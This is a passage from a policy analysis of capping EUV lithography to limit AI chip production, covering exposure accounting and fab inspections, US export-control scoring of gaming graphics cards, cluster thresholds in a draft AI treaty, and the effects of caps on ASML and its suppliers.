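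EUV is easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because a secret EUV factory is far harder to build than a secret uranium plant. But an inspector can discover that uranium is missing from a store by weighing what remains. An exposure leaves no such shortfall, so inspectors have to record it when it happens or infer it later from wafers, masks and materials. Exposure accounting would therefore depend more on continuous records than nuclear accounting does.

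### Inspectors in the factory

Two studies of AI treaties propose inspections at chip factories, though to track AI chips rather than exposures. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using visiting inspectors, cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews. Inspectors would check that a factory has the capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without permission. They rate this as highly feasible and think it could begin within a year. They also note that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips.

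Scher and Thiergart also propose that experts from several countries examine chip designs and test a few randomly chosen chips to confirm that they contain the control mechanisms an agreement requires. The group would be small and have strong information security, since the designs are among the industry's most valuable secrets. The same experts could also decide whether a set of masks counts as AI.

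Baker sets out what inspectors could do about each way of making AI chips secretly:

- If a factory under-reports what its machines make, instruments on the machines or their power supply could measure production. Inspectors could also monitor purchases of materials and watch what leaves the site.
- If a declared factory has hidden machines, inspectors could search for them and compare the building with its plans.
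- If the whole factory is secret, satellites, sales records from equipment suppliers and inspections at short notice could reveal it.

Baker's plan is "not a policy suggestion", but it shows that inspectors could do most of this work with methods that countries have already accepted for nuclear weapons. The instruments on machines are closest to exposure accounting. For a quota, they would also have to read the mask's identifier, which is simple in principle but would require changes to the scanner or its software. Baker doesn't estimate the cost of installing the instruments, and chipmakers would be reluctant to stop a scanner to do it.

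### Trade secrets and false records

The records would be valuable to a competitor. A log of exposures by mask shows how many EUV layers each process uses and how many wafers each customer ordered. TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts for individual customers. If the log also records how many chips the factory shipped, anyone with the log can work out the yield. For example, if 5,000 AI wafers hold 60 dies each and 180,000 of those 300,000 dies reach customers, the yield is 60%.

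For most purposes, a regulator needs only the mask's identifier, its class, the number of wafers and the time of each job. Inspectors could examine the full logs inside the factory and take away only the totals for AI and non-AI chips. Baker reports that nuclear inspectors work without seeing most of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles, but is unsure whether AI verification can protect secrets as well. Exposure totals look like one of the easier cases, because an inspector needs to know what a product is but not how the factory made it.

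A chipmaker could cheat by leaving exposures out of the log, but outside measurements would make this risky. ASML could report how many pulses each light source had fired. If the log omitted a tenth of the exposures, the source would have fired noticeably more pulses than the logged exposures required. Each exposure also needs a fresh coat of EUV photoresist, so purchases of it from a few suppliers give another rough total of exposures. Neither measurement is exact, because the dose varies between layers and some photoresist is wasted, so small omissions could escape notice.

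A cleverer way to cheat would be to record every exposure but give an accelerator's masks the identifiers of a phone processor's, so that all the totals would agree. Inspectors could catch this by choosing lots at random and looking at the wafers. A wafer of phone processors carries hundreds of small rectangles, while a wafer of the largest accelerators carries about 60 big ones. For less obvious cases, inspectors could compare the wafer with an image of the registered design.

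Inspectors would need to check only a small share of lots. TSMC's N3 factories make at least 160,000 wafers a month, or 6,400 lots of 25. If TSMC mislabelled 2% of those lots, the mislabelled wafers would be enough for about 0.7 gigawatts of Nvidia Rubin systems over a year. Inspectors who checked 150 random lots a month would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false label in the first month. If TSMC mislabelled 0.5% of lots, the chance would be 53% in the first month, but the cumulative chance would pass 95% by the fourth.

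Packaging provides a further check. Accelerators must be packaged with their HBM, so an inspector can compare the number of AI packages with the number of AI dies in the wafer records. A company that packaged 200,000 accelerators but declared wafers for only 150,000 would have to explain the difference.

These checks assume that the inspectors can choose the lots themselves and that the factory can't swap the wafers first. A company acting alone would struggle to get around the checks, since many engineers would know and any of them could report it. A government that controlled the factory could delay inspectors at the gate or threaten employees who talked. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents of this kind, with billions of dollars to spend on evasion. Against such opponents, inspectors would need to be in the factory permanently, with their own cameras and their own instruments on the scanners.

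## Gaming graphics cards and other consumer chips that can run AI

Gaming graphics cards are the hardest consumer products to keep out of a definition of AI chips, because they do the same arithmetic as AI accelerators. American export rules combine a performance threshold with a test of which market a chip is meant for, and so restrict only the most powerful gaming cards. The unrestricted cards are poor at training large models but run small ones well.

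### How the American rule scores a chip

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts each such step as two operations and multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the highest score counts. A second measure, performance density, divides the score by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in large numbers.

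The bureau's February 2025 text uses these measures as follows:

- The strictest category covers chips that score 4,800 or more, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- A second category covers scores from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and scores from 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92.
- Chips that score below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" escape both categories.

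| Chip | Score | Density | Covered if sold for data centres? | Covered as a gaming card? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5060 Ti | 1,518 | 8.4 | No | No |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 7.5 | Yes | No |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 9.5 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | Yes | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 accelerator | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | Not a gaming card |

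*Calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.*

The data-centre test is gamers' main protection. Without it, the rule would cover even the RTX 5070, which cost $549 at launch. But the test depends on what the seller intends, which a foundry can't determine by examining a wafer. The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out that the foundry rule's presumption is therefore so important, because it stops a foundry from simply assuming that the gaming exclusion applies.

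The score also leaves out much of what makes a chip good at running AI. Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China with a score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400, but gave it faster memory than the H100. The US government still began requiring a licence to export it to China in April 2025.

Later changes have mostly concerned who needs a licence. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review of exports to China, but only for chips that score below 21,000 and stay under a memory-bandwidth limit. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, Nvidia's H200 scores 15,832 and AMD's MI325X scores 20,800. The rule names both as examples, so the bureau probably chose its limits to fit them. In November the bureau formally ended a worldwide licensing scheme it had never enforced, and began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,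 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The summary of the November rule lists no change to the performance thresholds.

### How the RTX 4090 D got under the limit

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, also depended on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. It covered only chips whose links carried at least 600 gigabytes a second, far more than any gaming card could manage. This let Nvidia sell China the A800, an A100 accelerator with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the bureau replaced those criteria with simpler ones that left out link speed (Federal Register, 2023), and the RTX 4090 then needed a licence for China.

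Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D. The scores follow from the chips' speed on 16-bit numbers:

- RTX 4090: 330.3 trillion operations × 16 bits = 5,285
- RTX 4090 D: 294.2 trillion operations × 16 bits = 4,707
- H100: 989 trillion operations × 16 bits = 15,824

The RTX 4090 has 128 working processor blocks, and at its advertised clock speed each adds about 41 points to the card's performance score under the rule. Nvidia left 114 working in the 4090 D and kept the clock speed the same. It could have kept 116 and scored 4,790, still below the 4,800 threshold. An owner can push the 4090 D past 4,800 by raising its clock speed 2%, but the rule uses the highest figure the manufacturer advertises.

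Chinese gamers therefore lost 11% of the card's processing power, for games as well as AI. The next-generation RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, has as many graphics processors as the ordinary 5090, so buyers who only played games lost almost nothing. Nvidia instead cut its AI arithmetic speed by 29%, which brought its score down to 4,750. A second version, released later that year, also had a quarter less memory and a quarter less memory bandwidth.

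The 5090 D suggests that a threshold can push manufacturers to weaken a card's AI functions while keeping it good for games. Such limits may be hard to maintain if they rely on software. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers, but by May 2022 miners had removed the limit completely.

### What a gaming card lacks

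By the American score, three RTX 4090s match an H100. They are further behind in most other respects that matter for AI.

| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillions of operations a second | 330 | 419 | 989 |
| The same with 32-bit running totals | 165 | 210 | 989 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 24 | 32 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 1,008 | 1,792 | 3,350 |
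| Links to other chips, gigabytes a second in both directions | 64 | 128 | 900 |

*From Nvidia's published specifications. The H100 is the version for large servers.*

The second row matters for training, where AI developers usually keep running totals at 32 bits because rounding errors build up over a long run. Gaming cards drop to half speed when they do this but the H100 does not, so it takes six RTX 4090s to match the arithmetic of one H100 in training.

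Slow links between cards are a bigger handicap. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and training it takes about eight times as much memory because of the extra numbers that track how each parameter is changing. Training therefore needs at least 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090s, constantly exchanging data. Moving 140 gigabytes once takes 0.3 seconds over an H100's links, 2.2 seconds over a 5090's and 4.4 seconds over a 4090's. The H100's advantage shrinks when data leaves the server, because its network connection is also far slower than its internal links. Methods that need less communication also help consumer cards, but they don't fix the shortage of memory on each card.

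Running a model that fits on one card requires no links between chips. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes about 16 gigabytes with overheads. Each step of text generation reads those 16 gigabytes from memory, so memory bandwidth limits an RTX 4090 to about 63 steps a second for a single user, a 5090 to 112 and an H100 to 209. The 4090 launched at $1,599, while H100s cost around $30,000 each in 2025, so the gaming card is much better value for this use. Accelerators have the advantage when a company serves many users at once or runs models of several hundred gigabytes.

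A quota that exempted gaming cards would therefore slow the training of new frontier models more than it would limit the use of small ones. This would suit people who worry mainly about superintelligence.

### Gaming cards, Macs and phones at work on AI

Nvidia has forbidden most use of its gaming cards in data centres since the end of 2017, when it changed the licence for their drivers, presumably because it sells much more expensive chips for that purpose. Companies use the cards there anyway. Cloud marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod rent out RTX 4090s by the hour. In China, workshops have rebuilt 4090s with slimmer coolers that fit in servers, and some have doubled the memory to 48 gigabytes.

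Some consumer computers have far more memory than any gaming card. In 2025 Apple launched a Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes, which its graphics processors can use directly. That is enough to hold a compressed version of DeepSeek's R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Because R1 uses only 37 billion of them at each step, the Mac can run it at a usable speed for one person. The Mac would be poorly suited to training, because it scores roughly 1,500 by the American formula, a tenth of the H100's score. PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ chips also let the graphics processor use the computer's memory directly, but they offer only up to 128 gigabytes, and the memory is slower.

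The AI units in phones are much weaker. Apple rates the one in its A17 Pro, from 2023, at 35 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, it scores 280, so it would take 57 of them to match one H100. Such chips can run models with a few billion parameters for tasks like summarising messages. A threshold designed for AI accelerators doesn't need to be set anywhere near their level of performance.

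### Counting clusters instead of chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues regulates groups of chips rather than classifying individual ones. It requires monitoring for any group with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together over a network, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Gaming cards count toward these limits if someone could use them for AI.

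The number 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 works with 8-bit numbers at half its maximum speed:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, an unmonitored cluster reaches 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Its owner could secretly pass the first limit but would find it impractical to pass the second. A threshold below 16 H100s would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might still have to come down to 8 H100s. They also want to leave hobbyists alone, and point out that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

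Gaming cards are much cheaper for the same score. Enough RTX 5090s to exceed the limit would cost about $76,000 at their launch price of $1,999 each, though shops have often charged more.

| Hardware | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 modified in China (48 GB) | 48 | 27 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 |
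| Mac Studio (512 GB) | About 170 | 3 |
| Phone with an A17 Pro (8 GB) | 905 | 161 |

*Derived from the draft's limits. The last two rows treat shared memory as accelerator memory.*

The computing limit is about right for gaming cards. With 32-bit running totals, 38 RTX 5090s would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24, and slow links between the cards would probably make both take longer. The memory limit is too strict for Macs, because three of them would exceed it but would need over a year to reach even 10^22 operations.

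Counting every group of chips in the same place would also cover people who have nothing to do with AI. A film studio's rendering farm, an esports venue or an electronics warehouse could easily contain 38 RTX 5090s. The draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval before anyone transfers AI chips from a declared site, and it treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. A shop couldn't sell graphics cards under those rules. Read literally, the rule could also cover a stockroom of phones, since the draft lists their AI units as AI chips. The annex that defines AI chips would have to exclude phones and Macs, and ideally any card still in its box.

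The draft could also miss small purchases that add up to an illegal cluster. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. An RTX 5090 counts as 0.42, so someone could buy two from each of 19 shops and have enough for an illegal cluster, with every sale below the monitoring threshold.

Inspectors would struggle to find a small cluster of gaming graphics cards. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as clusters get smaller, finding hidden ones is the first part of an AI agreement to become unworkable. Satellites can reliably spot facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The cards in a cluster of 38 RTX 5090s use about 22 kilowatts. Even for accelerators that companies sell in bulk, Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of 20.2 million to their owners. Gaming cards would probably be harder to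 trace because they pass through thousands of shops. The paper leaves consumer graphics cards out of its analysis and calls for further research on whether they could be used to break an agreement.

The United States now has its own cluster rule, with a much higher threshold. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This limit equals 758 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a cluster. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days, so this threshold is far too high for their purposes.

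The American rule shows why limits on individual chips aren't enough. Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it wasn't allowed to import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

### What an exemption for gaming cards would leak

The leak depends mainly on how many cards end up in AI clusters. About 70 RTX 5090 chips fit on a wafer, so if 80% of them work, a million cards need about 18,000 wafers. The chips are made on a 5 nm-class process that takes 10 to 14 EUV exposures per wafer.

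| RTX 5090s diverted to AI in a year | H100-equivalents | EUV exposures for the processors | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 42,000 | About 20,000 | 0.03–0.04 |
| 1 million | 420,000 | About 200,000 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 10 million | 4.2 million | About 2 million | 3–4 |

*Derived estimates, at 591,000 exposures per scanner per year. Graphics memory might add half as many exposures again.*

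A million gaming cards diverted to AI would add little computing capacity. Patel expects the United States to add 20 gigawatts in 2026. If that were all H100s, at about a kilowatt each, it would be 20 million chips. The gaming cards would add 2% to that by score, and about 1% in training arithmetic. The real share would be smaller, because newer accelerators do far more per kilowatt than an H100.

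Ten million cards would be a serious leak, and a strict quota on accelerators would give AI companies a reason to buy that many. A wafer of RTX 5090 chips has just under half the total score of a wafer of H100s, which use a similar process, and can do about a quarter of the training arithmetic. The cards also need no HBM. A chipmaker that couldn't legally use its spare EUV capacity for accelerators might therefore want to sell gaming cards to AI customers instead.

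Checking masks wouldn't stop AI companies from using gaming chips. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 5090 and in the server edition of its RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of memory and is meant for data centres, so the chips are identical when they leave the scanner. An exemption would have to apply to finished gaming cards, with a limit on how many each company could sell under it. Gamers would rarely notice a limit somewhat above normal sales, but it would prevent AI companies from buying millions of cards.

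### What including them would cost buyers

If gaming cards counted toward an AI quota, they would compete with accelerators for space in it. A wafer of RTX 5090 chips goes into about $110,000 worth of cards at launch prices, while a wafer of H100s goes into about $1.5 million worth of accelerators. Under a quota on exposures, Nvidia would give up over $13 of accelerator sales for every dollar of gaming cards it made, and would probably stop making the cards that counted.

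The number of buyers affected would depend on the threshold. If the quota counted only gaming cards that scored 4,800 or more, the RTX 5090 would probably disappear or return in a version like the 5090 D, and most gamers would notice nothing. If the quota dropped the data-centre test and applied the density threshold to all chips, it would cover the RTX 5070 and every more powerful card in that generation. Gamers would be left with entry-level cards while the memory shortage is already making graphics cards expensive. Film studios, engineers and university researchers would also lose their cheapest source of computing power.

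## What a cap would do to ASML and the next generation of lithography

A cap set at ASML's 2026 output would reduce the company's growth but not its present income. A complete stop in EUV deliveries would remove about a third of its sales. ASML could afford its research in either case, but a cap would change which research is most profitable. If the rule limits the number of machines, the best investment is in faster ones, which would weaken the cap.

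### ASML's income

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. According to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, €11.6 billion of that came from new EUV machines, just under half of ASML's sales of new equipment. Most of its other sales came from DUV machines and from servicing and upgrading equipment already in factories.

ASML underestimated its 2026 sales. In January, ASML (2026) forecast €34 to €39 billion. By July the forecast was €43 to €45 billion, and in October, after a record quarter of €11.7 billion, ASML raised the lower end to €44 billion. Evertiq reports that ASML also said its planned output would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

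| Billions of euros | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 11.6 | About 16.8 |
| DUV, measurement and inspection machines | 12.9 | About 16.1 |
| Servicing and upgrades | 8.2 | About 11.8 |
| Total | 32.7 | 44–45 |

*The first two rows for 2026 apply growth rates that ASML gave in July. The third assumes that the fourth quarter matches the third.*

In a July interview about its results, ASML (2026) said that its sales to memory makers would grow by 75% this year and its sales for advanced logic by about 25%. Memory sales are also growing more in euros, with an increase of roughly €6 billion. A cap would therefore block the sale of many machines that memory makers want while phone and PC makers are short of memory.

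In 2024 ASML told investors that its annual sales could reach €44 to €60 billion by 2030. It is reaching the bottom of that range in 2026, four years early. If a cap froze its business at the 2026 level, its sales would still be at the low end of what it had projected for 2030.

### Three caps compared

ASML's €11.6 billion for 48 machines in 2025 works out to an average of €242 million each. Four of those were High NA machines, which cost about €350 million each according to heise online, so the other 44 averaged about €232 million. That is well above the €170 to €200 million that heise online gives for a standard machine. The true average may be even higher, because ASML earned part of the price of some machines later, when it upgraded them at the customer's factory.

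The next table uses €240 million per machine and compares ASML's plans with three rules that start in January 2027.

| Rule | Machines, 2027 and 2028 | EUV sales in 2027 | EUV sales in 2028 | Two-year loss against plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 85, then 110 | €20.4bn | €26.4bn | None |
| Cap at 2026 output | 65 a year | €15.6bn | €15.6bn | €15.6bn |
| Cap at the 2025 level | 48 a year | €11.5bn | €11.5bn | €23.8bn |
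| Full stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | €46.8bn |

*Derived estimates at constant prices. They leave out any High NA machines beyond these totals.*

ASML would earn as much from EUV machines under a cap at 2026 output as it does now. The €15.6 billion is income it hopes for, which depends on AI investment. Nordqvist (2026) notes in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that customers can still change their forecasts before the machines arrive. If they lowered them, a cap at this level might cost ASML very little.

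Under a cap of 48 EUV machines a year, ASML would sell 17 fewer than in 2026 and lose about €4 billion, or 9% of this year's sales. That loss is smaller than the comparison with ASML's plans suggests. If its other business held steady, its total sales would still be higher than in any year before 2026.

A full stop would cost ASML about €16 billion a year in sales compared with 2026, leaving about €29 billion, close to its total sales in 2024. That would be a severe loss for a growing company, but ASML would survive.

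These estimates assume that a cap wouldn't change DUV sales, but it probably would. A factory that makes N3 chips needs DUV scanners for about 50 layers, so a chipmaker that can't get EUV machines for a new factory may not order the DUV machines either. But some chipmakers would buy extra DUV machines to replace EUV layers with repeated patterning. The two effects probably wouldn't cancel exactly, but no public evidence shows which would be larger.

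The effect on ASML would also depend on how much notice it had. In July ASML was close to having all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and already had many for 2028. A cap from January 2027 would force it to postpone or cancel 20 to 37 machines, most of them already ordered, and someone would have to decide which customers lost theirs. A cap announced two years ahead would avoid most of that, but chipmakers would rush to take deliveries before it began.

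### Higher prices, upgrades and servicing

ASML could raise its prices, since customers would be competing for fewer machines. It could recover the lost profit without recovering all the lost sales, because it would avoid most of the cost of the machines it didn't build. In 2025, making its new equipment cost about 46.5% of the selling price. If that holds for EUV, a €240 million machine earns a gross profit of about €128 million.

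| Cap and year | Price rise that restores planned sales | Price rise that restores planned gross profit |
|---|---|---|
| 65 machines, 2027 | 31% | 16% |
| 65 machines, 2028 | 69% | 37% |
| 48 machines, 2027 | 77% | 41% |
| 48 machines, 2028 | 129% | 69% |

*Derived estimates. They assume that ASML's cost per machine stays the same, although some fixed costs would fall on fewer machines.*

Chipmakers could probably pay the smaller increases. Patel's estimate that EUV makes up 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer implies that a 41% rise in machine prices would add at most 11 or 12% to that cost. For DRAM the figure would be 4 to 8%. The increase would apply only to wafers printed on new machines. The shortage would raise consumer prices much more than ASML's higher machine prices would.

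Governments might not let ASML keep the scarcity premium. If they auctioned a permit for each delivery, chipmakers would pay that premium to the government, and ASML would bear the whole loss from the cap. Dutch politicians would presumably accept a cap more readily if ASML kept the premium.

Upgrades could replace more of the income ASML would lose under a cap. ASML earned €8.5 billion from servicing and upgrades in the first nine months of 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Many upgrades are now mainly software, so chipmakers don't have to stop their machines for long. ASML's Dassen said of customers that "whatever they can do to increase productivity, they will take it".

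The earlier estimate was that upgrading 100 old machines to the speed of the current model adds as much capacity as 30 new machines. Those 30 machines would cost €7.2 billion at €240 million each, which works out to €72 million per upgrade, so a chipmaker that couldn't buy a new machine might pay €70 million or more for an upgrade. But ASML has been selling these upgrades for two years, and each old machine needs only one. Nordqvist also points out that extra scanner output is useful only if the rest of the factory keeps up.

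A cap at 2026 output would remove €4.8 billion from ASML's plan for 2027. To replace it, income from servicing and upgrades would have to grow by about 40%, on top of any growth ASML already expects. That income is growing at roughly that rate this year, so upgrades could cover part of the gap but probably not all of it. If the cap counted upgrades as new capacity, ASML would lose this option. That further loss is hard to estimate because ASML reports servicing and upgrades as one figure.

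### What the research money pays for

ASML's research spending rose from €2.0 billion in 2019 to €4.7 billion in 2025. ASML doesn't say how much of this goes to EUV, but it lists the main projects, which include the current standard machine, its successor (the NXE:3800F), better output from machines already in factories, and High NA EUV. The spending also covers DUV and inspection machines.

In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it describes as the result of 25 years of engineering. A stronger source helps only if the wafer stages also speed up. Otherwise, the time saved is lost waiting for the next wafer. The NXE:3800E combined a stronger source with faster stages and a new wafer handler, and its rated output was 37% higher than the previous model's.

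High NA machines get their finer resolution from a larger numerical aperture (NA), which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The smallest feature a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k₁ depends on the process. Both kinds of EUV machine use light of 13.5 nanometres, but standard machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33 and High NA machines 0.55. At a k₁ of 0.33, the smallest feature shrinks from 13.5 to 8.1 nanometres, which in principle allows 2.8 times as many features in the same area.

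ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines by the end of 2025. ASML expected volume production to begin in 2027, but Intel started in 2026. Samsung and TSMC made their own commitments to High NA in September.

Larger masks should raise the output of High NA machines by about 40% by letting each shot cover the full area of a standard EUV shot. High NA optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of eight in one direction and four in the other. With today's masks, each shot therefore covers only 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the standard area, and the machine needs about twice as many shots per wafer.

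The larger mask matters more for AI chips than for phone chips. A 100-square-millimetre phone processor fits into the half-size shot, but an 800-square-millimetre accelerator doesn't, so its maker has to split the design or join two shots very precisely. High NA machines therefore suit phone and laptop processors better than accelerators for now. The larger mask will reduce that advantage, and a regulator who exempted the machines because of it would soon have to reconsider.

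### Faster scanners under a machine cap

If the next generation of EUV scanner is 37% faster, as the last one was, a cap of 48 machines a year would allow as much new capacity as 66 of today's machines provide. That is slightly more than ASML's entire low-NA output in 2026.

Machines already in factories also get faster. TSMC doubled the number of wafers each machine processed per day between 2019 and 2023, a gain of 19% a year. Much of that came from fixing the problems of a young technology, so chipmakers are unlikely to repeat it. But if output per machine rose 10% a year, EUV exposures would still grow by a third in three years, even with no new deliveries.

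High NA makes the number of machines an even less reliable measure of capacity, because one High NA exposure can replace two or three standard ones on the finest layers. The next table shows how many standard machines, each processing 220 wafers an hour, one High NA machine could replace.

| Standard exposures that one High NA exposure replaces | High NA at 175 wafers an hour | With 40% more output |
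|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

*Derived estimates from ASML's rated speeds.*

Most EUV layers need only one standard exposure, so a High NA machine is worth buying for only a minority of layers today. A machine cap would make it worth buying for more of them. ASML would also prefer to sell High NA machines under a cap. If all 48 permitted machines were High NA, ASML would earn €16.8 billion from them, about what it expects from all EUV machines in 2026. It couldn't build that many soon, but the cap would push it to shift production toward High NA.

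A cap on the number of EUV machines could lead chipmakers to buy more productive ones. Fisheries have had a similar problem for decades, with owners buying bigger boats with better engines when regulators limited the number of boats. A cap could instead limit the combined rated output of new machines, but that wouldn't account for High NA's ability to replace several exposures with one.

Faster scanners would spare phone and PC makers the effects of a cap for a while, but they would also weaken a cap meant to slow AI, unless another rule reserved the extra capacity for other chips.

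### Whether a cap would slow the research

A cap could harm innovation because ASML pays for research out of sales, and it would have less reason to develop new machines if it expected to sell fewer. The long development of EUV gives this argument some support. ASML introduced its standard EUV platform in 2013, shipped the first machine for volume production in 2018, and worked on High NA for almost ten years. Investors might not let ASML start such a project if they feared a cap at the end of it.

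ASML's accounts suggest that it is unlikely to run short of money. Its sales are rising by about €12 billion in 2026. ASML's *Q1 2026 financial results* (2026) put research costs at €1.2 billion in the first quarter, and they were €1.3 billion in the second. At that pace, they would reach about €5.0 billion for the year, only €0.3 billion more than in 2025, and would fall from 14% of sales to 11%.

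ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, nearly twice what it spent on research. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, wrote that engineers wanted fewer slow procedures so they could spend their time on engineering, a problem more sales wouldn't fix.

ASML could still fund its research if EUV sales stopped completely. At this year's expected margins, its other business would earn about €16 to €17 billion in gross profit, more than three times its research budget. But ASML would have little reason to spend that money on EUV machines it couldn't sell, and would probably move engineers to upgrades, DUV, inspection and packaging equipment. The argument that a cap would hurt innovation is therefore strongest against a full stop, and against a cap that everyone expects to last ten years or more.

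Scarcity can also bring in research money. For most of EUV's 17-year development, ASML earned far more from older machines than from EUV, and its customers helped pay for the work. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and contributed about €1.4 billion to its research, partly to speed up EUV. Chipmakers that couldn't get enough machines under a cap would have a similar reason to pay for the development of faster ones.

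I think a cap at 2026 output would change the direction of research but leave its pace about the same. ASML would work harder on speed and High NA, and less on building machines cheaply or in large numbers. Under a cap on exposures, a faster scanner wouldn't let the chipmaker print more wafers, so ASML would gain most from machines that do more with each exposure, which again favours High NA.

A machine cap could slow High NA because new machines improve when customers use them, and a chipmaker with a permit for only one delivery might choose the proven model over the one that still needs work. Intel's early start makes this less of a worry than it would have been two years ago.

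### Suppliers

ASML buys about 80% of the materials and parts in its machines from other companies. If a €240 million machine costs about €112 million to build, suppliers receive up to €90 million of that. A cap at 2026 output would give suppliers up to €1.8 billion less than they could expect for 2027, but no less than they receive now. A full stop would cost them nearly €6 billion a year.

Many suppliers would find this harder than ASML would, because they don't have its income from upgrades. Carl Zeiss SMT, the most important case, is the only supplier of ASML's optics, according to longform.social, an unofficial summary of the annual report. If Zeiss dismissed its mirror specialists during a long stop, ASML couldn't return to its old output when governments lifted the rule, and phone makers could be short of EUV capacity for years afterward.

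Suppliers might also react before any cap exists. ASML's plan for 2027 and 2028 requires them to hire people and buy equipment now. A supplier that thinks a cap is likely would be wise to wait, and if one important supplier waits, ASML builds fewer machines. A serious public debate about a cap could therefore reduce output somewhat even if governments never adopted one.

### Rival machines and light sources

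Under a cap at the 2025 level, chipmakers would want at least 62 more machines in 2028 than ASML could deliver. At current prices, that unmet demand would be worth about €15 billion a year, more than the $9 billion that EUV reportedly cost to develop. This would give investors a strong reason to fund a competitor.

Whether a competitor could serve that market depends on the wording of the rule. A limit on ASML alone wouldn't restrict any other company. A limit on all EUV scanners would cover a copy of ASML's machine, but not Substrate, a start-up that wants to print chips with X-rays. A limit on any machine that prints features below a certain size would cover both.

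Another start-up, xLight, could be a problem much sooner. It is developing a light source powered by a particle accelerator and wants to connect it to ASML's scanners. If that worked, chipmakers could speed up their existing scanners without buying new ones or the upgrade from ASML. A rule that counted ASML's deliveries and upgrades would not cover this increase.

A rival scanner will take longer, because a newcomer would need optics as good as Zeiss's. Chipmakers already have a reason to look for a rival, since ASML is expected to fall short of demand, and a cap would make the shortage larger and, more importantly, longer. A start-up that needs eight years to build a working machine would gain nothing from a shortage that ends in 2029, but it could raise a lot of money if investors expected the shortage to last until 2035.

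## How precise a cap can be and still be enforced

Governments could limit AI hardware at four points: when ASML delivers a scanner, when a chipmaker uses it, when a factory produces an AI chip or HBM stack, and when someone installs the chips in a data centre. Later limits do less harm to phones and PCs, but inspectors have to visit more places and see more confidential information.

| | Machine deliveries | Machine use | AI chips and HBM | Data-centre clusters |
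|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is counted | New EUV scanners, and perhaps upgrades | Exposures, either all of them or only those for AI | Accelerators, HBM stacks and wafers with vias | Computing power and memory in one place |
| Firms and sites | One seller, five main buyers | Five main owners, at most dozens of factories | One dominant foundry, three main HBM makers, and their packaging plants | Hundreds of large sites, tens of thousands of small ones |
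| What inspectors must see | Delivery records and the machines themselves | Light-source pulses for a total; masks and wafers for an AI-only count | Chip designs, wafers, packaging records and shipments | Chip inventories, power use, network links and possibly workloads |
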